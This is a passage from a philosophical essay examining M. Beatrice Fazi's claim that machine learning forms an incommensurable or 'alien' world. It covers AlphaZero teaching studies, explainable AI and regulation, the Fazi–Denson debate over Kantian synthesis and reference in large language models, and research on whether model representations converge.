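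In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The grandmaster had made the natural move, putting the bishop directly on the square it retreats to. The displaced pawn exposes Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after training. Another player did worse after training on a concept that involved giving up material for space. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize the king's safety more than AlphaZero does.

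The study had only four players, all of whom received the training, so there was no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A player could also have chosen AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The researchers selected concepts for being teachable, so the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Some of the discarded 97.6% was probably noise or applied to a single position, so it needn't all be alien thought.

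Still, the study poses a problem for the stronger reading of Fazi's argument. People apparently learned something from a machine's internal abstractions without sharing any experience of life with it. They did share a board, a set of rules and an aim, and teaching may require no more common ground than that. AlphaGo Zero shared the same things with human players, because DeepMind gave it the rules of Go.

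The results fit Kuhn's distinction between translation and interpretation quite well. Schut and colleagues struggled to put the concepts into words, and used puzzles to avoid needing a common language. The grandmasters learned from examples of use, like the student of phlogiston. So Fazi seems right that translation is a poor model for explaining machines, but wrong if she means that little can replace it. But chess is an easy case. No agreed rules define a good decision by a medical or financial model, and few of the people affected by its decisions have expertise comparable to the grandmasters'.

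### Accountability and regulation

Fazi doesn't treat incommensurability as an excuse for leaving machine learning unexplained. In the 2019 article she agrees that deciphering it is becoming more urgent as its influence grows, and acknowledges the complaint that companies escape accountability by keeping their algorithms private. In *Beyond Human* she adds that even a door handle is a black box to most people who use it, but a deep-learning system also makes decisions about matters such as credit or healthcare. People have handed over some of their power to decide, so they have reason to demand transparency about how the system uses it.

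Fazi's main example of XAI is a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. On her account, DARPA wanted interpretable models that were no less accurate in their predictions, with interfaces that would explain them to users. Some projects built networks from smaller, more understandable modules, and others drew on the psychology of human expertise. Fazi observes that the resulting explanations would serve people and that the machine could operate without them. She also notes that nobody agrees on what such an explanation should represent. Neither point shows that the programme was a mistake. An explanation can be useful to people even if the machine doesn't need it.

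In a note, Fazi mentions the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. The regulation lets people contest significant decisions made by algorithms and, in her words, "sketches the contours" of a right to explanation. She doesn't work out what her argument would mean for that right. If she is correct, a regulator couldn't expect an explanation of a network's decision in human terms, but could still demand error rates, tests of how the decision changes with the input, and a person with the authority to overrule it.

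In the 2019 article, Fazi touches on the popular message that the robots are out to get us. She says she doesn't underestimate real concerns about unemployment or the speed of AI development, but she thinks the fear also reflects an older sense that life and mechanism are opposed. This interpretation leaves open how likely the feared outcomes are.

Fazi's use of the word "alien" carries a political risk. In *Enchanted Determinism: Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, Campolo and Crawford examine how people claim superhuman accuracy for AI systems whose results they cannot explain. Fazi avoids "superhuman", but a company could just as easily use "alien" to avoid telling a customer why its system turned her down. The company can still answer for its choice to use the system, even if no one can translate the network's workings into human terms.

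## Synthesis in large language models and the exchange with Shane Denson

Fazi earlier argued that people and neural networks have no common ground, using programs that play Go and recognise digits as her examples. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the best-known networks have been ones that write readable English, which seems to be common ground and so appears to challenge her argument. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) turns to these systems and argues that a large language model makes a representational reality of its own.

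Fazi begins with the phrase "synthetic media". People who call a text or picture synthetic usually mean that it is artificial, like synthetic leather. Fazi returns to an older meaning of synthesis, putting things together, which doesn't imply that the result is fake. In the abstract of her Duke talk, which Duke FHI published, she applies the word to the processes AI uses rather than to their outputs.

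### Kant on synthesis

Kant defined synthesis, in the most general sense, as the act of putting different representations together and grasping them in one cognition. He distinguished three aspects of it. Someone listening to "Happy Birthday", for example, takes in each note as it sounds (apprehension in intuition), keeps the earlier notes in mind as later ones arrive (reproduction in imagination), and recognises the whole as that tune (recognition in a concept). Without remembering the earlier notes, the listener would hear only separate sounds.

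Kant also asked what makes this combining possible. Philosophers call questions about the conditions of experience or knowledge transcendental. He answered that all the representations must belong to one consciousness, so that "I think" could accompany each of them. If three people each hear one word of "Waves are rising", none of them has heard the sentence. Kant called this condition the transcendental unity of apperception.

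Fazi takes from Kant the general idea that a mind is "a structure that structures", and asks whether a language model could be one too. She doesn't claim that a language model goes through all three of Kant's syntheses, and a model has no senses to supply the first.

### How vectors carry structure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each, called a vector or an embedding. In one of Fazi's examples, a model connects the English "sea" with the Italian "mare". The toy version below adds "mountain" and "montagna" and uses only two numbers per word.

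| Word | One set of vectors | The same set, turned a quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| sea | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| mare | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| mountain | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| montagna | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |

To translate "mountain", a program can take its vector, add the one for "mare" and subtract the one for "sea". In the first set this gives (4, 1) + (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (4, 2), which is "montagna". In the second set every vector is different, but the same calculation gives (−2, 4), which is again "montagna". "Sea" is also still 1 away from "mare" and 3 away from "mountain". The individual numbers therefore mean nothing by themselves, and the structure is in the relations between vectors. These relations don't show what the things named are like, for example that the sea is wet.

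Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, and training sets these numbers as the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Context matters too, since "mare" is also English for a female horse. In each layer, the model adds some information from the surrounding tokens to each token's vector, so "mare" gets a different vector in a sentence about stables than in one about Italian beaches. The model uses the resulting vectors to calculate a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

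### Synoptic computing and a world within

Fazi calls this kind of processing "synoptic computing" because it gives a view of a whole. She uses "synopsis" in its Greek sense of "seeing all together", rather than to mean a summary. This probably happens in the mixing of vectors, where the model relates many tokens to one another at once.

Fazi grants that the model's words lack a referent, the thing in the world that an expression stands for. The model can link "sea" to "mare", but not to childhood summers by the Mediterranean. It still has to organise its embeddings and their relations into a coherent whole, which she calls a "world within" the model and describes as "not the world as such but a world".

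This is a transcendental argument, from coherent text to the unity the model must have to produce it. It supports some kind of unity, but a bilingual dictionary is also coherent, and nobody thinks it has a world. Fazi can reply that a dictionary, unlike the model, doesn't generate new sentences. It is less clear how much unity a world needs. A model may contradict in one conversation what it produced in another, and Fazi calls the whole "stable (if imperfect)" without saying how imperfect it can be.

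### Denson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), Denson agrees with Fazi that language models produce real language and that they do so through synthesis. But he thinks that if the language is real, the world within the models cannot be closed.

He relies on a 1974 paper by Donald Davidson. A conceptual scheme is a way of organising experience, and conceptual relativists hold that what counts as real depends on the scheme. Davidson proposed to identify schemes with languages, counting languages that can be translated into each other as one scheme. A wholly different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours. But if we met creatures whose noises we could not translate at all, we would need some way to tell that the noises were language and not something like coughing. Davidson found no test that didn't depend on our understanding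 at least part of what the creatures said. To understand any of it, we would have to assume that they agreed with us about most things, and we could identify particular disagreements only against that background.

Fazi insists that a model's output is language, and people read it without much trouble. If Davidson's argument is right, that output can't come from a wholly separate conceptual scheme.

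Denson's main example is hallucination, the production of plausible text that is false or invented. Suppose a chatbot cites a court case that never took place. A lawyer can catch the mistake only by taking "court", "judge" and "1987" in the chatbot's text to mean what they mean in her own speech, because a text about some other world couldn't make false claims about ours.

Denson has a good answer to the objection that the vectors are alien even if the words aren't. Vectors aren't a language, so nobody translates between them and English. The electrochemical activity in a brain isn't English either, and we don't conclude that the brain has a conceptual scheme of its own. People deal with an interface that gives them words, and never converse with the vectors.

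He also explains how the words come to be about our world. The people who wrote the training texts had bodies and beliefs, and mostly wrote about things around them. Training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output, but the beliefs together still shape what the model produces. As for the summers by the Mediterranean, Denson suspects that a model trained on enough poetry from the region would associate "mare" with childhood about as well as most English or Italian speakers do.

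Denson rejects the closed world and wants to replace the Kantian model behind it. The early Jean-Paul Sartre, developing the phenomenology of Edmund Husserl, argued that experience doesn't need an "I" to hold it together. Someone who walks round a tree gets a series of partial views, and these merge without any thought of "I am looking at a tree". Husserl's term for this is *Gegenwärtigung*, or presencing. Denson suggests that a model's vectors combine in a similarly impersonal way, and that the common world provides whatever unity there is. He acknowledges that this is only a sketch, and I think it is much less convincing than the argument from Davidson, because the views of the tree merge through the movement of a body, which a text-only model doesn't have.

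Denson doesn't put machines on a par with people. He thinks Heidegger's description of animals as "poor in world" may be unfair to animals but about right for machines.

### Fazi's reply

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi stands by her thesis and first corrects Denson's account of her reasoning. She thinks a model's language is real because all production of language, human or otherwise, combines representations into unified structures. She never inferred that it is real from a likeness between models and minds.

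Denson had worried that Kant's "I think" brings a human self into the machine. Fazi answers that Kant's transcendental subject is a logical condition of knowledge, "wholly empty of content" in Kant's words, and not a person. On her account, a model's unity belongs to a structure that refers to itself and requires no self or awareness. She thinks presencing is the more anthropomorphic idea because it describes lived experience. Denson had recommended it partly because it is rooted in human experience, so she seems to be right on this point. But Kant used the "I think" to explain why a set of representations belongs together, and without a self, Fazi needs another explanation. Being stored in the same network isn't enough, because the entries in a payroll database are stored together too.

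Fazi holds that people, not the model, find a hallucination plausible and judge it to be an error. The model calculates a probable continuation whether a court case it cites is real or invented. She has long thought that glitches, too, "exist in the eye of the beholder". She argues that people and machines exchange tokens, but not necessarily meanings.

This is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't answer the example. The ink on a map behaves the same way wherever the town really is, yet a map that puts the town on the wrong side of the river is still wrong. People make the judgement, but whether they judge correctly depends on the court records. Fazi also says that, from the model's perspective, outputs are "true insofar as coherent with its encodings". If every output results from the encodings, it is hard to see what would count as false, and calling an output "true" would then add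 no information.

Denson holds that there is one world, while Fazi counts three: the machine's, the human one, and a shared one that people and machines still have to construct. She compares the situation to the arrival of aliens, who would come from their own world even if we managed to cooperate with them. Denson had used the same image, but he wanted to admit the alien into our world, while she expects a shock to both worlds. The comparison supports Denson's view more than she intends. Aliens from another planet would still live in the same universe, under the same physics, and could point at the same Moon as us. Their "own world" would be a different home and a different way of thinking, which Denson can accept. And if the shared world is where people and models exchange text, that text might refer to ordinary things, whatever goes on inside the model.

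Fazi also rejects the charge of relativism. She thinks Davidson misread Kuhn and Feyerabend, neither of whom held that all systems of knowledge are equally good. Kuhn came to describe incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms and not whole languages, and Feyerabend thought that people could overcome it through practice and immersion. As in *Beyond Human*, Fazi allows comparison between human and machine thought, and interpretation without translation, which is enough to answer the charge. However, local incommensurability is very close to the partial failure of translation that Davidson allowed, and partial failure requires a shared background. In the same reply, Fazi repeats that humans and machines share no experiential ground, so that background would have to come from somewhere else.

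Her last disagreement with Denson is over representation, which he had proposed setting aside for a while to consider synthesis on its own. Fazi thinks this is impossible with computers because the symbols that older programs manipulate and the vectors that neural networks learn are both representations. She also doubts that anyone has the unmediated access to reality that presencing seems to offer.

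In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish two senses of "representation". Engineers use the word for any internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers also want to know what makes the encoding stand for one thing rather than another. Fazi is clearly right in the engineers' sense, because no one could describe how a language model works without mentioning its encodings. But the phrase "representational reality" suggests the philosophers' sense, which requires her to explain what the vector for "sea" stands for if it doesn't stand for the sea.

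### Between parrots and understanding

In 2021 the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. Fazi finds their points about the models' limits compelling, but she dislikes the metaphor because it again treats the machine as an imitator of people. In the 2024 article she also remarked that it might be unfair to birds. Noam Chomsky's dismissal of the models as glorified autocomplete, she thinks, also treats them as imitators. She thinks the inquiry should start from the fact that they don't write as humans do.

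Fazi doesn't conclude that the models understand anything. She reserves judgement on whether AI can make meaning, and says that its outputs could be real even if it can't. Krämer is firmer, holding in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* that chatbots neither understand language nor have access to the world, and that people restore the missing depth by interpreting the text. Fazi agrees that readers supply the reference to our world, but she thinks the model organises its material into a world before anyone reads the text.

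She also distances herself from computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational process. She prefers to explore the reverse hypothesis, that computation could be one type of mind. This distinguishes her from the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, whose "computational Kantianism" interprets Kant's account of the mind in terms of computation.

Fazi's position is closer to that of Leif Weatherby, her co-author on *Digital Theory*. Structuralists hold that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, which the toy vectors illustrate rather well. *Computation and its Connotations*, a post on Wolfendale's blog deontologistics, welcomes Weatherby's book *Language Machines* for finally applying structuralism to deep learning. Fazi agrees with Weatherby that language and language models have an internal logic, and she shares his criticism of the idea that language's main function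 is to refer to things. But Weatherby treats language as a cultural system, whereas Fazi is interested in thought as a structure. She calls herself an unconventional structuralist, if she is one at all.

### Whether a model's text refers to our world

Much of the exchange is about Kant and Sartre, but Fazi and Denson could resolve that part either way and still disagree about reference. When a chatbot writes "The Colosseum is in Rome", Denson holds that the sentence is about the Colosseum because the model got its words from people who were writing about it. Fazi holds that the model has only related tokens to one another, and that the reader connects the sentence with the building.

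Denson's side has a strong precedent in ordinary speech. Nearly everyone who mentions Aristotle knows of him only through what other people have said or written, yet they still refer to him. Perhaps a chatbot's text refers in the same way. But on the usual account of how a name passes from speaker to speaker, each speaker intends to use it for the same person, and neither Fazi nor Denson ascribes intentions to a model. So Denson has to hold that the history of the words is enough without the intention. I think it probably is for the text, since we treat a sentence in an automatically generated weather report as being about the weather. It doesn't follow that anything inside the model refers to our world, so Fazi's idea of a world within could still be true of the model's internal workings.

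### Do different models converge?

Machine-learning researchers have been studying a related question, whether different models represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model learned from images and another from text. If each model builds a world of its own, one might expect those worlds to differ, but Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

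To test this, researchers give two models matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and compare the resulting vectors. The vectors themselves needn't match, any more than the two columns in the toy table do. A local measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. A global measure compares the pattern of similarities across all the items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual comparisons. Global scores rise with the length of the vectors even when the two sets are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Vector length affects neighbour counts less.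 With *n* items and *k* neighbours each, unrelated models overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both flaws by shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of the sea might go with a caption about a mountain, and recalculating the score many times. They counted only similarity well above the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Different models still had the same items as neighbours, even across images and text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. They named this weaker result the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

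Later work has mostly tried to explain the split. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues examine dozens of pretrained models and thousands of runs of theoretical ones, and conclude that studies disagree because they use different criteria for alignment. Training methods and objectives determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the choice of test data affects the scores, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

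The surviving agreement counts against a strong reading of Fazi, in which each model's world is closed off from everything else. A text model and an image model are unlikely to put the same items next to each other by chance. The most likely explanation is that both kinds of data come from one world, which is roughly Denson's account of indirect reference. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may instead have picked up human habits of noticing and grouping things. Gröger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla that extends the comparison to biological vision, which bears more directly on Fazi's claim that people and machines have no common ground.

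Even perfect convergence wouldn't establish reference. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Landau and Keren accept that embeddings align across images and text, but reject the idea that this reveals an underlying reality. They take a reason from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs whenever a system encounters a dog, and sometimes when it encounters a horse in bad light, the state could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, with none. Correlations can't settle which, and two systems with the same correlations would share the problem.

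Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the state does for the system. Researchers would have to find the parts of a model that carry a representation, trace how later parts use them, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task. If the vector for "sea" helped a model give correct answers about tides, and caused wrong ones when researchers altered it, Denson would have some evidence about the model's internals as well as its text.
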